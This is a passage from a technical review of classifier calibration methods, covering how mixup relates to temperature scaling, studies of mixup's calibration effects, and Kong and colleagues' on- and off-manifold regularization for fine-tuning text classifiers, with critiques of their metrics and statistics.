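Zhang and colleagues prove that mixup with a suitable mixing distribution lowers ECE when p and n are both large and comparable (Theorem 3.1). When p is very small relative to n, any fixed amount of mixup raises ECE (Theorem 3.2). They also show that, if the classes are far enough apart, the benefit of adding a little mixup grows with p/n.

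The reason lies in the estimation error. Each of the p numbers in w has an error with variance 1/n, and together these errors add about p/n to the squared length of w. They make the scores larger without making them more informative, so the classifier is overconfident. According to the proof, the correct logit difference for a new example is c times the classifier's own, where

c ≈ |θ|² / (|θ|² + p/n)

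Dividing the logits by 1/c would calibrate the classifier perfectly, which makes the ideal temperature 1 + (p/n)/|θ|².

Mixup replaces each product yᵢxᵢ with the product of a mixed label and a mixed input. Multiplying these out and averaging over all pairs gives

w(λ) = [1 − 2λ(1 − λ)] · w + 2λ(1 − λ) · x̄ȳ

where x̄ and ȳ are the average input and the average label. If the classes are balanced (ȳ = 0) or the data are centred (x̄ = 0), the last term disappears. For λ drawn from Beta(α, α), the average of λ(1 − λ) is α / (2(2α + 1)). Mixup therefore multiplies w by

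1 − α/(2α + 1) = (α + 1)/(2α + 1)

Multiplying w by this factor multiplies every logit by it too, which is the same as dividing by a temperature of (2α + 1)/(α + 1). In this model, mixup is temperature scaling with a temperature that α fixes before training:

| α | Equivalent temperature | A confidence of 0.95 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 0.94 |
| 0.4 | 1.29 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.88 |
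| Very large | 2.00 | 0.81 |

Both theorems follow from comparing this fixed temperature with the ideal one. When there are 1,000 examples and θ has length 1, the ideal temperature with 500 parameters is 1.5, so α = 1 is exactly right. With 10 parameters the ideal is 1.01, and the same α makes the classifier badly underconfident. With 2,000 parameters the ideal is 3, which no α can reach, so mixup reduces the classifier's overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it.

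Fitting a temperature on enough held-out data would recover the ideal value in all three cases. The theorem therefore shows that mixup can improve on an uncorrected model, but it gives no reason to expect mixup to do better than temperature scaling. The two methods also have the same accuracy here, because shortening w doesn't change any predicted class.

Zhang and colleagues extend the result to out-of-domain data, modelled as clouds centred on a new vector θ′. Mixup still lowers ECE provided θ′ does not extend much further than θ in the direction of θ. But a temperature fitted on the old domain does as well here too. In the example with 500 parameters, if moving to the new domain halves θ·θ′ from 1 to 0.5, the ideal temperature doubles to 3, while mixup with α = 1 and the fitted temperature both give 1.5.

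Mixup has a practical advantage in this setting because it needs no held-out labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest using it on small samples, where corrections after training are less common. On a dataset as small as Khan and Misri's smallest, a reasonable guess at α may be safer than a temperature fitted on a handful of texts.

The paper's experiments show the same pattern in neural networks as in linear classifiers. The researchers trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with α = 1, varying the width from 10 to 3,000 neurons per layer and the depth from 1 to 24 hidden layers. Mixup lowered ECE in the larger networks and sometimes raised it in the small ones. Fine-tuned language models are at the large end of this scale. A model with 395 million parameters and 2,818 training examples has about 140,000 parameters per example, far more than the moderate ratios the theorems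 cover.

Unlike temperature scaling, mixup can also change what a network learns. In *Pushing Boundaries*, Fisher, Meng and Papyan (2024) examined the last-layer vectors of image networks trained with mixup. The vectors for mixtures of two classes formed narrow channels along the boundary between those classes, with the most even mixtures in the middle. They argue that the network has low confidence on a test image whose vector falls in such a channel and is also more likely to misclassify it. If so, mixup could separate doubtful cases from clear ones better than any single temperature, but they didn't compare their networks with temperature-scaled ones.

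### When no single temperature works

Mixup does better than temperature scaling in a theoretical case where classes overlap. Chidambaram and Ge (2023) study this case in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*. Sport and business, for example, overlap in articles about football clubs' finances.

Their simplest example places all inputs on a line. Class 1 examples are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and class 2 examples between s and 1 + s, where s is a number from 0 to 1. The two classes overlap between s and 1. Classes 3 and 4 form an identical pair far away, and so on up to k classes. The correct output is 50% for each class where two overlap and 100% for one class elsewhere.

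Suppose a network has memorised its training set, so that it is almost certain of every training label, and its logits change little over very short distances. It will then give a new input in the overlap the label of the nearest training example. It will be almost certain of that label, which is right half the time.

Raising the temperature T lowers this confidence but moves the probability to the wrong classes. Suppose 100 classes overlap completely in pairs, and assume for simplicity that the network gives equal logits to the 99 classes it doesn't predict. The best T puts 50% on the predicted class and spreads the other 50% over the remaining 99, at about 0.5% each. The partner class should have 50%, but its logit equals those of the 98 impossible classes, and dividing by T keeps them equal. Chidambaram and Ge prove that the error grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, even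 if T is chosen using the true probabilities.

In this theorem, error means the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities across all classes. ECE uses only the predicted class, so it would not detect the problem. In the example, confidence and accuracy are both 50%, so ECE is zero. If the classes overlap by half, the network is right 75% of the time, and the best T makes it 75% confident everywhere, when it should be 50% confident in the overlap and 100% confident outside it. ECE is again zero, but the confidences are useless for deciding which texts to send to a human.

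Mixup fixes this on the line because mixtures of training examples cover it. Any point in the overlap lies between many pairs of examples. Some pairs come from class 1, some come from class 2, and some have one example from each. The model minimises the loss at that point by outputting the average label of the mixtures that land there, which gives a substantial share to both classes. Chidambaram and Ge prove that the calibration error then stays below a constant, however many classes there are and however much they overlap. The constant isn't zero, so the result guarantees reasonable but not perfect calibration.

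Extending the proof to more dimensions requires mixing more examples at once. In a plane, mixtures of two examples lie on line segments, and even a huge number of segments covers no area, so the network could predict anything between them. Mixtures of three examples fill triangles. Filling a volume in d dimensions takes mixtures of d + 1 examples. The smaller BERT produces vectors of 768 numbers, so it would need mixtures of 769 texts. The proof also mixes only examples that are fairly close together and assumes that classes that don't overlap are far apart. Chidambaram and Ge conjecture that two examples are enough in practice because real networks are smoother than the proof assumes, but they don't prove it.

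Another experiment used artificial data with two Gaussian classes in 300 dimensions and 4,000 training examples. As the classes moved closer together, the ECE of an ordinary network with temperature scaling rose from 4.1 to 46.9 points. With two-example mixup, it rose only from 11.6 to 19.5. Mixing five examples reduced the ECE for the closest classes to 10.2.

The temperature scaling in this experiment probably went wrong. A large enough T pushes any two-class model's predictions to about 50%, which gives a log loss of ln 2, or 0.69, so a well-fitted T should never do much worse. The reported log losses for the closer classes were 3.7 and 4.3, so the fitting procedure must have stopped far short of the best value. The same problem affects the paper's image experiments. On CIFAR-100 without added label noise, the log loss after temperature scaling was 5.5, while a uniform guess over 100 classes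 scores 4.6. These experiments therefore can't show that mixup beats a properly fitted temperature, though the theorem doesn't depend on them.

### Calibration after temperature scaling

The most direct comparison comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, who applied temperature scaling to the mixup models as well as the ordinary ones. They trained four sizes of ResNet on four image datasets with three values of α, which makes 48 comparisons with ordinary training, and averaged each result over three runs. According to the appendix to their paper, they set aside 5,000 images to fit T (10,000 for Tiny-ImageNet). The results for ResNet-50 are typical. Each cell gives ECE in points before and after temperature scaling:

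| Dataset | No mixup | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2.7 → 0.9 | 1.9 → 1.0 | 9.5 → 1.2 | 13.7 → 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.0 → 0.8 | 2.2 → 1.1 | 6.3 → 1.2 | 11.5 → 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12.5 → 2.4 | 6.6 → 1.9 | 3.9 → 2.6 | 7.4 → 2.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20.5 → 1.2 | 7.5 → 1.3 | 3.9 → 1.5 | 7.4 → 1.7 |

Before temperature scaling, mixup had the lower ECE in 29 of the 48 comparisons. Afterwards it was lower in only 7, and 6 of those were on CIFAR-100. Choosing T on the test images themselves gave similar results, so the problem isn't that T was harder to fit for the mixup models. The appendix repeats part of the comparison with histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy that its bin had on held-out data. Mixup was worse in 15 of those 18 cases, so the problem isn't specific to temperature scaling either.

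Temperature scaling alone lowered ECE on Tiny-ImageNet by about 19 points. Adding mixup then raised it by an average of 0.1 to 0.5 points, depending on α. On CIFAR-100, α = 1 raised ECE after scaling by 0.1 points but raised accuracy by 3.6 points, a trade most users would accept. So mixup does little harm to calibration once T is fitted, and the reason to use it on these datasets is to improve accuracy. But the accuracy gain was unreliable, since the same α slightly lowered accuracy on SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet.

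Two of the networks started from pretrained weights, so they are the closest match to fine-tuning. On Tiny-ImageNet, the larger one's ECE after scaling was 2.0 points without mixup, 1.6 with α = 0.1 and 2.7 with α = 1. The smaller one's ECE was slightly worse with mixup than without it at every α.

To explain the results, Wang and colleagues split mixup into two parts, using a formula from earlier work. Let λ̄ be the average share of the larger component. The mixed label is then

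ỹᵢ = ȳ + λ̄(yᵢ − ȳ) + noise

and the mixed input follows the same rule. The first part shrinks every label toward the average label, and the noise averages out to zero. With ten balanced classes and α = 1, λ̄ is 0.75, so shrinkage turns the label for the correct class from 1 into 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.775 and gives 0.025 to each of the others. This is label smoothing under another name.

They then trained networks with only some of mixup's components. Shrinking inputs and labels without the noise raised ECE after temperature scaling by 0.6 to 2.2 points on average, depending on the dataset. Mixing labels but not images raised it nearly as much. Two variants that kept hard labels (mixing only within a class, or mixing inputs alone) had lower ECE than ordinary training on three of the four datasets. But these variants lost mixup's accuracy advantage, and on Tiny-ImageNet they were more than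 three points less accurate than ordinary training.

This result is compatible with Thulasidasan and colleagues' finding that mixing inputs with hard labels did not help, though the two seem to conflict. Soft labels lower confidence on all inputs, which improves ECE when nothing else is lowering confidence. Temperature scaling lowers confidence more precisely, and once it is applied, the important factor is how well the model distinguishes easy inputs from hard ones. Soft labels probably make the model worse at this because they pull it toward the same moderate confidence on every input.

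Wang and colleagues' remedy keeps the mixed inputs and gets rid of the soft labels. It mixes the same two examples twice, with ratios λ₁ and λ₂, and runs both mixtures through the network. If the network is linear between the examples, the resulting logits z₁ and z₂ are weighted averages of the logits of the original examples, and two equations with two unknowns recover them:

zₐ = [(1 − λ₂)z₁ − (1 − λ₁)z₂] / (λ₁ − λ₂)

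Suppose two examples are mixed twice, with ratios λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.2, and the model's logits for one class are 5 on the first mixture and −2 on the second. The recovered logit for the first example is (0.8 × 5 + 0.1 × 2)/0.7 = 6. Training then compares each example's recovered logits with that example's hard label. The divisor is λ₁ − λ₂, so the division magnifies any error when the ratios are close, and the researchers therefore kept them at least 0.5 apart.

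The method works best when it repeats the procedure in every block of the network. In that form, it was 0.4 to 3.4 points more accurate than ordinary training, and its ECE after scaling was 0.04 to 0.5 points lower. It adds little computation because two mixtures yield two examples. Wang and colleagues tested it only on images, and the difference in ECE is too small to justify using it for calibration alone.

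Their results don't refute Chidambaram and Ge's theorem, because ECE would not detect the failure it describes. Log loss would, because it depends on the probability of the correct class even when the model predicts another. After temperature scaling, mixup had a lower log loss than ordinary training on CIFAR-100, about the same on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and a higher one on Tiny-ImageNet. Overlap between similar classes might explain the gain on CIFAR-100, but Tiny-ImageNet has many similar classes too. It is still unknown whether mixup helps with ambiguous texts, and finding out would require a measure that covers more than the predicted class.

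### Mixup in an ensemble

An ensemble averages the predictions of several models, which usually improves both accuracy and calibration. Combining it with mixup can undo the calibration gain. In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) tested three kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Training the members with mixup raised accuracy each time but also raised expected calibration error (ECE).

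Averaging an ensemble's predictions reduces confidence whenever its members disagree. If three models give a class 90% and a fourth gives it 20%, the ensemble gives it 72.5%. This helps if the members are overconfident. But if mixup has made them underconfident, averaging lowers confidence further and raises accuracy, which widens the gap between the two. Wen and colleagues found the same problem with label smoothing, so soft labels in general are the likely cause.

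CAMixup decides separately for each class whether to apply mixup. After every epoch, it compares accuracy with average confidence on held-out images of each class, and it mixes a class in the next epoch only if confidence is at least as high as accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it applied mixup to cats and dogs, which are hard to tell apart, in more than 80% of epochs, and to cars and ships in fewer than 10%. In one set of CIFAR-100 experiments, an ensemble had an ECE of 3.0 points without mixup, 4.2 with it and 2.4 with CAMixup. Accuracy was at most 0.2 points lower with CAMixup than with full mixup.

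CAMixup needs enough held-out examples to estimate accuracy for every class, and Wen and colleagues used 2,500 images. With that much data, fitting one temperature to the ensemble's averaged output, which other researchers have proposed for the same problem, is easier than using CAMixup. Adding temperature scaling to CAMixup further improved its calibration on familiar images, but not on corrupted ones.

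### Choosing alpha

ECE can't show whether α is too high or too low, because it ignores the direction of each gap. The signed gap does:

gap = accuracy − average confidence

A negative gap (accuracy minus confidence) means overconfidence, and a positive gap means underconfidence. Suppose a text classifier without mixup is 85% accurate and 91% confident on held-out texts, a gap of −6 points. With α = 0.4 it might be 86% accurate and 84% confident (+2), and with α = 1, 86% accurate and 76% confident (+10). The last model's gap is larger than the first's and in the opposite direction, so the right response is to lower α. Checking the gap in each confidence bin is also useful because opposite gaps cancel in the average. In Wen and colleagues' plots for CIFAR-100, only the models trained with mixup had positive gaps.

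No single α suits every dataset. In the ResNet-50 results above, α = 0.1 gave the lowest ECE before scaling on the two datasets where ordinary training was miscalibrated by less than 5 points, while α = 0.5 did best on the two where it was miscalibrated by more than 12. It therefore makes sense to measure miscalibration without mixup first. If it is small, mixup is more likely to overshoot than to help. Values between 0.1 and 0.5 are reasonable to try when it is large, although they come from image experiments and may not carry over to mixing inside a language model. Each value of α requires a new training run, whereas trying another T takes only a moment.

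With enough held-out texts to fit T, the raw gap matters much less, and it makes more sense to choose α by accuracy or by log loss after temperature scaling. The fitted T also shows the direction of the error, since a value below 1 means the model was underconfident. Mattei and Loureiro's safeguard of forbidding temperatures below 1 is a poor fit for mixup because it would leave an underconfident model unchanged.

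## Fine-tuning with on-manifold and off-manifold samples

Raising α in ordinary mixup lowers confidence on every input. Kong and colleagues wanted to control confidence separately on familiar text, where it should match accuracy, and on text from unseen classes, where the model should favour no class. Their method makes two altered copies of each training text. The on-manifold sample is altered slightly and given a soft label. The off-manifold sample is altered more strongly, and training encourages the model to spread its probability evenly over the classes for that sample.

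### The training objective

The method minimises a sum of three terms:

total = L + a · R_on + b · R_off

L is the ordinary log loss on the real texts, and a and b are weights. R_on is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the soft labels of the on-manifold samples and the model's outputs, which is zero when the two are equal. R_off is minus the average entropy of the model's outputs on the off-manifold samples. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread:

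H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

The entropy of the output is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. With 15 classes, the maximum is 2.71. Minimising R_off therefore pushes the output toward 1/15 per class, the ideal response to a text that belongs to none of them. The method doesn't need real texts from unseen classes because it makes substitutes from the training set.

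### One training step

Suppose a batch contains a post about hockey and a post about space travel. The network receives the hockey post as an embedding with 768 numbers per token. To make the on-manifold sample, the method goes through these steps:

1. Pick a partner at random from the same batch, here the space post.
2. Add a random number between −0.0001 and 0.0001 to every number in the hockey post's embedding.
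3. Run the result through the network and calculate how a change in each number would affect the distance between its features and the space post's.
4. Move every number by 0.0001 in the direction that reduces this distance. Only the sign of the gradient counts, so all numbers move equally far.
5. Pull back any number that is now more than 0.0001 from its original value.
6. Attach the label 90% hockey, 10% space.

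The method keeps each number in the embedding within 0.0001 of its original value, so the perturbed embedding stays in a box around the original. For example, a random start might move a number from 0.5 to 0.50003, and the gradient step would then move it to 0.49993, which is within the limit. If the random start were 0.49996 instead, the same step would lead to 0.49986, and the method would pull the number back to 0.4999.

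The off-manifold sample is made without a partner, and its box has a radius of 0.001, ten times that of the on-manifold box. After a random start, every number moves by 0.001 in the direction that increases the log loss on the correct label, hockey, and so lowers its predicted probability. This is a common way to build an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to cause a mistake. The method then places the result on the surface of the box and rewards high-entropy predictions there. One update of the network's weights lowers all three terms.

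For all six datasets, Kong and colleagues used these radii, a label share of 0.1 for the partner, and weights of 1, but they tuned the competing methods for each dataset.

Ordinary fine-tuning needs one forward and one backward pass per batch. This method adds two samples, and each needs one pair of passes to find its direction and another pair for training. The total is five forward and five backward passes, provided the program reuses the partner's features from the pass over the real texts. Finding a direction doesn't require gradients for the weights, so those backward passes take less computation. Training therefore probably takes a little over four times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, but running the finished model takes no more.

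A reimplementation shouldn't copy the paper's distance formula literally. Kong and colleagues print the distance to be minimised as

D(u, v) = ⟨u/‖u‖, v/‖v‖⟩

This is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Minimising it would push the hockey post's features away from the space post's while the label moved toward space, the reverse of the interpolation the paper describes. Minimising 1 − D instead fixes this. The same formula appears in the preprint and the published version, but it may be only a misprint. Anyone using the code Kong (2020) released as *Calibrated-BERT-Fine-Tuning* should still check that similarity to the partner rises after the gradient step.

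### Differences from straight-line mixup

Kong and colleagues object that mixup follows a straight line between two examples, which may leave the data manifold if the manifold is curved or has gaps. Gaps are likely in text. *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2022) starts from earlier findings that text embeddings form separate clusters. Following the network's own features within a small box should keep the sample closer to real texts.

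However, the default box is so small that the sample hardly moves. A token's vector can move at most √768 × 0.0001, or about 0.0028. Two unrelated word vectors of length 1 are about 1.41 apart, so a token's vector of that length would move at most 0.2% of the way to an unrelated word, while the label moves 10% of the way. In mixup, the input and the label move by the same proportion.

This comes close to deliberate manifold intrusion. The network trains on the hockey post with a label of 100% hockey and on an almost identical copy with a label of 90% hockey. If it can't tell the two apart, its best output is the average, 95%. The partner changes from batch to batch, so over time the other 5% spreads over all classes in proportion to their frequency. In that case, the on-manifold term acts almost like label smoothing. Kong and colleagues consider their soft labels more adaptive than label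 smoothing because each involves at most two classes, but this matters only if the network can detect which partner a sample has moved toward.

Moving the embedding slightly might improve calibration, since thousands of small changes that all push in the same direction can have a large combined effect. The results suggest that this effect is weak at the default radius. With the on-manifold term alone, ECE was 4.48 points on the 15-topic version of 20 Newsgroups and 6.76 on the full version, compared with 4.35 and 6.15 for label smoothing. At a radius of 0.01, the on-manifold term did better than label smoothing on both, with 2.77 and 5.00 points, so moving the embedding seems to help once the movement is large enough.

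### Whether adversarial steps leave the manifold

The off-manifold term relies on the assumption that adversarial directions lead out of the data manifold. Kong and colleagues cite two earlier papers for this assumption, but only one supports it well. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) found that ordinary adversarial images leave the manifold, but that other adversarial images stay on it, so a high loss alone doesn't prove that a point lies outside.

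In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied artificial data on high-dimensional spheres and proved a bound that links a classifier's error rate to the average distance to the nearest error. The bound explains how a classifier with few errors can still have one close to almost every point. But the errors lie on the sphere, which is the data manifold in this setting, so the result doesn't show that adversarial directions lead off the manifold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that real images are not spread uniformly over a sphere and concludes that the sphere result probably can't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

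*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) supports the assumption better, with a geometric argument. When a manifold has far fewer dimensions than the space around it, many directions lead away from it. If real texts occupied a flat 50-dimensional region of a 768-dimensional space, on average only 50/768, or 6.5%, of a random step's squared length would lie along that region. Almost any step, including random noise, would leave the manifold. The adversarial gradient is not random, though, and could point along the manifold toward another class more often than noise does.

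Some direct evidence for text comes from VinAI, a research lab that worked on the textual defence mentioned above. The lab approximated the region of real text embeddings with a generative model. Ordinary test texts lay close to this region even though the generative model had not trained on them, while texts altered by attacks tended to lie further away. But those attacks produced actual texts, and the lab measured the embeddings that came out of a language model, whereas Kong and colleagues change the numbers that go into the network.

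The distinction between on-manifold and off-manifold samples is less clear in the input embedding space. Only a finite set of points there corresponds to real texts, so even a change of 0.0001 produces a point outside that set. Both samples therefore lie outside it, the off-manifold one slightly further. The off-manifold sample is still close to its original, since each token's vector moves by at most 0.028, about a fiftieth of the distance between two unrelated word vectors of length 1.

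Some researchers also argue that adversarial changes are more than artefacts. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) cites work showing that these changes contain features models can learn from, which would make the altered inputs reasonable. Rewarding a uniform output on such inputs could then teach the model to ignore useful information.

For calibration, it matters more whether low confidence on these off-manifold samples carries over to real text from unseen classes. A film review belongs to an unseen class if the classifier was trained only on newsgroup topics, but it is still ordinary English and may not resemble a hockey post with adversarial noise. The best evidence is therefore the model's confidence on such texts.

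### Measuring detection with NBAUCC

A simple detector flags every text whose confidence is below a threshold. Its precision is the share of flagged texts that really belong to unseen classes, and its recall is the share of unseen-class texts that it flags. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Kong and colleagues average F1 over 50 evenly spaced thresholds up to a chosen limit u:

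NBAUCC = (1/50) Σᵢ F1(u · i/50), for i from 1 to 50

NBAUCC stands for normalized bounded area under the calibration curve. The main results use a limit of 0.5 and multiply the score by 100. The same measure is also used for misclassification detection, where the detector should flag wrong predictions on familiar text.

They explain the choice with two imaginary models, each tested on two familiar and two unseen-class texts:

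| Model | Confidence on familiar texts | Confidence on unseen-class texts | AUROC | NBAUCC, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | 0.90 and 0.95 | 0.80 and 0.85 | 1 | 0 |
| Well calibrated | 0.90 and 0.95 | 0.10 and 0.15 | 1 | 0.773 |

AUROC, the usual measure, is the probability that a random familiar text gets higher confidence than a random unseen-class text. Both models rank the texts perfectly, so both score 1. But the miscalibrated model detects the unseen texts without false alarms only if the threshold lies between 0.85 and 0.90, and no threshold up to 0.5 flags anything. For the well-calibrated model, F1 is 0 for thresholds up to 0.10, about 0.67 up to 0.15 (where the detector finds one of the two texts) and 1 from there to 0.5. (The paper's explanation swaps the names of the two models, but its table is consistent.)

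The objection to AUROC is sound for users who have no unseen-class texts to help them choose a threshold. With such texts, they can set the threshold at 0.87, so good ranking is enough. AUROC is also useful for checking whether a training method separates the two groups better or just lowers confidence everywhere.

NBAUCC can improve when a model becomes less confident, even if the lower confidence is useless. The 15-topic test has 5,833 familiar and 1,699 unseen-class posts. Dividing a classifier's logits by a very large temperature would lower every confidence to about 1/15, or 0.067. Every threshold from 0.07 upward would then flag all the posts, with a recall of 100%, a precision of 23% and an F1 of 0.37. NBAUCC would be about 32, more than three times the 9.69 that Kong and colleagues' full method achieved on this test. The model's ECE would be about 80 points, so NBAUCC has to be read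 together with ECE. NBAUCC also depends on the proportion of unseen-class texts in the test set, which makes scores from different datasets hard to compare.

### What each term contributes

Kong and colleagues tested the two terms separately on 20 Newsgroups. In the 15-topic version, the unseen-class texts are posts from the other five topics. In the full version, they are film reviews from SST-2. The last column of each table gives NBAUCC for unseen-class text with a limit of 0.5, and all results are averages over five runs. These are the results for 15 topics:

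| Terms added to ordinary training | On-manifold radius | Accuracy | ECE | Unseen-class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.42% | 9.24 | 2.66 |
| Off-manifold only | – | 86.48% | 6.51 | 6.22 |
| On-manifold only | 0.01 | 88.73% | 2.77 | 7.94 |
| On-manifold only | 0.001 | 88.29% | 3.52 | 7.39 |
| On-manifold only | 0.0001 | 87.93% | 4.48 | 5.33 |
| On-manifold only | 0.00001 | 87.61% | 4.69 | 3.83 |
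| Both | 0.0001 | 87.44% | 3.69 | 9.69 |

And for all 20 topics:

| Terms added to ordinary training | On-manifold radius | Accuracy | ECE | Unseen-class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.55% | 11.61 | 21.65 |
| Off-manifold only | – | 83.90% | 7.98 | 55.40 |
| On-manifold only | 0.01 | 85.60% | 5.00 | 35.80 |
| On-manifold only | 0.001 | 85.69% | 4.43 | 38.00 |
| On-manifold only | 0.0001 | 85.12% | 6.76 | 43.87 |
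| On-manifold only | 0.00001 | 85.39% | 6.35 | 35.70 |
| Both | 0.0001 | 84.53% | 4.43 | 63.92 |

The off-manifold term helps with film reviews. Removing it from the full method lowered the score from 63.92 to 43.87, and using it alone gave 55.40. What the model learns from adversarial noise therefore carries over to very different, real text, regardless of exactly how the noise relates to the manifold.

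Posts from unseen newsgroup topics were much harder to detect. Kong and colleagues note that removing the off-manifold term lowered the score less here, from 9.69 to 7.94, and suggest that the on-manifold term also helps to detect text from a similar source. But the 7.94 comes from a radius of 0.01, whereas their comparison for film reviews kept the radius at 0.0001. At 0.0001, the score on the 15-topic version fell to 5.33, a drop of 45%, compared with 31% for film reviews. The claim that the off-manifold term matters less for similar sources therefore depends on the choice of radius.

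On familiar text, the on-manifold term can do better alone than when combined with the off-manifold term. With 15 topics and a radius of 0.01, it had a lower ECE than the full method (2.77 versus 3.69) and was 1.3 points more accurate. With 20 topics and a radius of 0.001, it matched the full method's ECE and was 1.2 points more accurate. So the paper's claim that removing either term worsens performance doesn't hold for accuracy and ECE. Used alone, the off-manifold term reduced accuracy by 0.9 and 0.7 points compared with ordinary training.

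The full method's advantage in detecting its own misclassifications also depends on the threshold limit used in the measure. On the 15-topic version, the full method scored 9.10 with a limit of 0.5, while the on-manifold term alone, with a radius of 0.01, scored 8.08. Both scored 18.35 with a limit of 0.7. With a limit of 1, which includes every possible threshold, the on-manifold term alone did better, scoring 27.40 to the full method's 26.50.

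These tables report no standard deviations, so small differences may be noise. Kong and colleagues compared their method with others, including temperature scaling, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on five random seeds. The paper gives the significance level as 0.5, presumably a misprint for 0.05. At 0.5, a one-sided test would indicate a difference half the time when none exists.

Even at 0.05, five seeds allow only a weak test. It calculates the difference between two methods for each seed, ranks the differences by size and adds up the ranks in favour of each method. If the methods were equally good, all 2⁵ = 32 combinations of wins and losses would be equally likely. Winning on all five seeds gives the lowest possible one-sided p-value, 1/32 or 0.031. The lowest two-sided p-value is 0.0625, so a two-sided test can never reach 0.05. Eight competing methods and six datasets also make 48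 comparisons of ECE, in which the method would be expected to win on all five seeds once or twice by chance alone. All five runs used the same training and test texts, so the test can show only that a result doesn't depend much on the random seed, not that it would hold on new data.

### Sensitivity to the settings

The radius of the on-manifold box matters little when both terms are used. Kong and colleagues found stable results between 0.00001 and 0.01, and accuracy began to fall only above 0.1. The larger radius in the tables above therefore seems to help mainly when the on-manifold term is used alone, which is why the paper recommends tuning the two terms together.

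The off-manifold radius needs more care. If it is too small, ECE rises sharply because the model becomes underconfident. The ordinary loss asks for a confident answer on the real text, and the off-manifold term asks for a uniform one at nearly the same point. Suppose a network with 15 classes couldn't distinguish the two inputs at all. Leaving out the on-manifold term, its best probability p for the correct class would minimise

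−ln p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/14)

The minimum is at p ≈ 0.43, so the network's confidence on its training texts would be 43% even if it classified every one correctly. A real network can distinguish the inputs to some extent, so it is less underconfident than this, but the underconfidence grows as the box shrinks.

If the radius is too large, detection of unseen-class text gets worse, because the network can give a uniform output far from the real texts without changing much near them. The useful radius is therefore intermediate and depends on the model and the weight of the regularization term.

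The partner's share of the soft label had little effect on accuracy or detection, but ECE began to rise when the share exceeded 0.2. Kong and colleagues note that the on-manifold radius doesn't have to be smaller than the off-manifold radius, because the weights also affect each term's strength. In their best 15-topic run for ECE, the on-manifold radius was ten times the default off-manifold radius, so the names describe the samples' purpose better than their distance from real text.

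### Related and later methods

Other researchers have addressed the weaknesses of fixed labels and small boxes in different ways. In the same year as Kong and colleagues, Guo (2020) proposed a more flexible mixing rule for placing text samples outside the manifold in *Nonlinear Mixup*. The network learns the label's mixing ratio from the mixed input, so a 70/30 input need not have a 70/30 label. Guo found higher accuracy than with ordinary mixup and tighter, more widely separated class clusters. Tight clusters may help accuracy, but they don't ensure calibration, because a classifier can be extremely confident about a text that falls in the wrong cluster.

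Later work has modelled the manifold explicitly. The textual defence from 2022 trains a generative model on the embeddings of real texts. These embeddings form separate clusters, so the generator's input includes a discontinuous part, without which it could produce only one connected region. The defence moves each new text's embedding to the approximated manifold before classification. *Breaking the Adversarial Robustness-Performance Trade-off in Text Classification via Manifold Purification* (2025) uses a different generative model, a continuous normalizing flow, and moves only embeddings that appear to lie off the manifold, along the shortest path back to the region of clean data.

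Both methods correct the input, whereas Kong and colleagues teach the classifier to be unsure about it. Correcting a perturbed input makes sense because its original label still applies, and the classifier may well recover that label from the nearest clean embedding. But correcting an input from an unseen class could do harm. For example, moving a film review into the region of hockey posts would replace an uncertain prediction with a confident wrong one. The 2025 paper corrects adversarial and out-of-distribution samples in the same way, so a system that expects unseen classes should flag them before any correction.

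*Geometrically Regularized Transfer Learning with On-Manifold and Off-Manifold Perturbation* (2025) describes MAADA, a framework for transfer to new domains. MAADA splits an adversarial perturbation into on-manifold and off-manifold parts. It keeps predictions consistent along the manifold and smooths the decision boundary in regions with little data. This suits out-of-domain text better than rewarding uniform outputs, because the training labels still apply.

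These later methods mainly aim to improve accuracy under attack or in a new domain, so their success is little evidence of how they affect ECE. They offer a better way to decide what counts as off-manifold than a fixed radius, but they require training another model or estimating the manifold's directions.

### Choosing settings and recognising failure

The choice of terms should depend on the inputs the classifier will receive. If every text will belong to one of the training classes, the on-manifold term alone is the better starting point. It avoids the loss of accuracy from the off-manifold term and needs only three forward and three backward passes per batch. Radii of 0.001 and 0.01 gave the best ECE on the two versions of 20 Newsgroups, and a label share of 0.1 is a reasonable first value. Ordinary label smoothing is a useful control, because if it achieves the same ECE, the gradient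 steps add computation without improving calibration.

The off-manifold term is worth adding if unseen classes are likely. To tune it, one can leave a few classes out of training and use their texts as unseen-class examples, as in the 15-topic version. The final test should use other unseen classes. Detecting a different sort of text, such as film reviews among newsgroup posts, is too easy to be the only check.

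The radii may not carry over to another encoder, because a change of 0.001 is 10% of a typical embedding value of 0.01 but only 1% of a typical value of 0.1. It therefore makes sense to measure the typical size of the values first and scale the radii accordingly. To catch most programming errors, it is enough to check on a single batch that the on-manifold step increases cosine similarity to the partner and that the off-manifold step increases the log loss.

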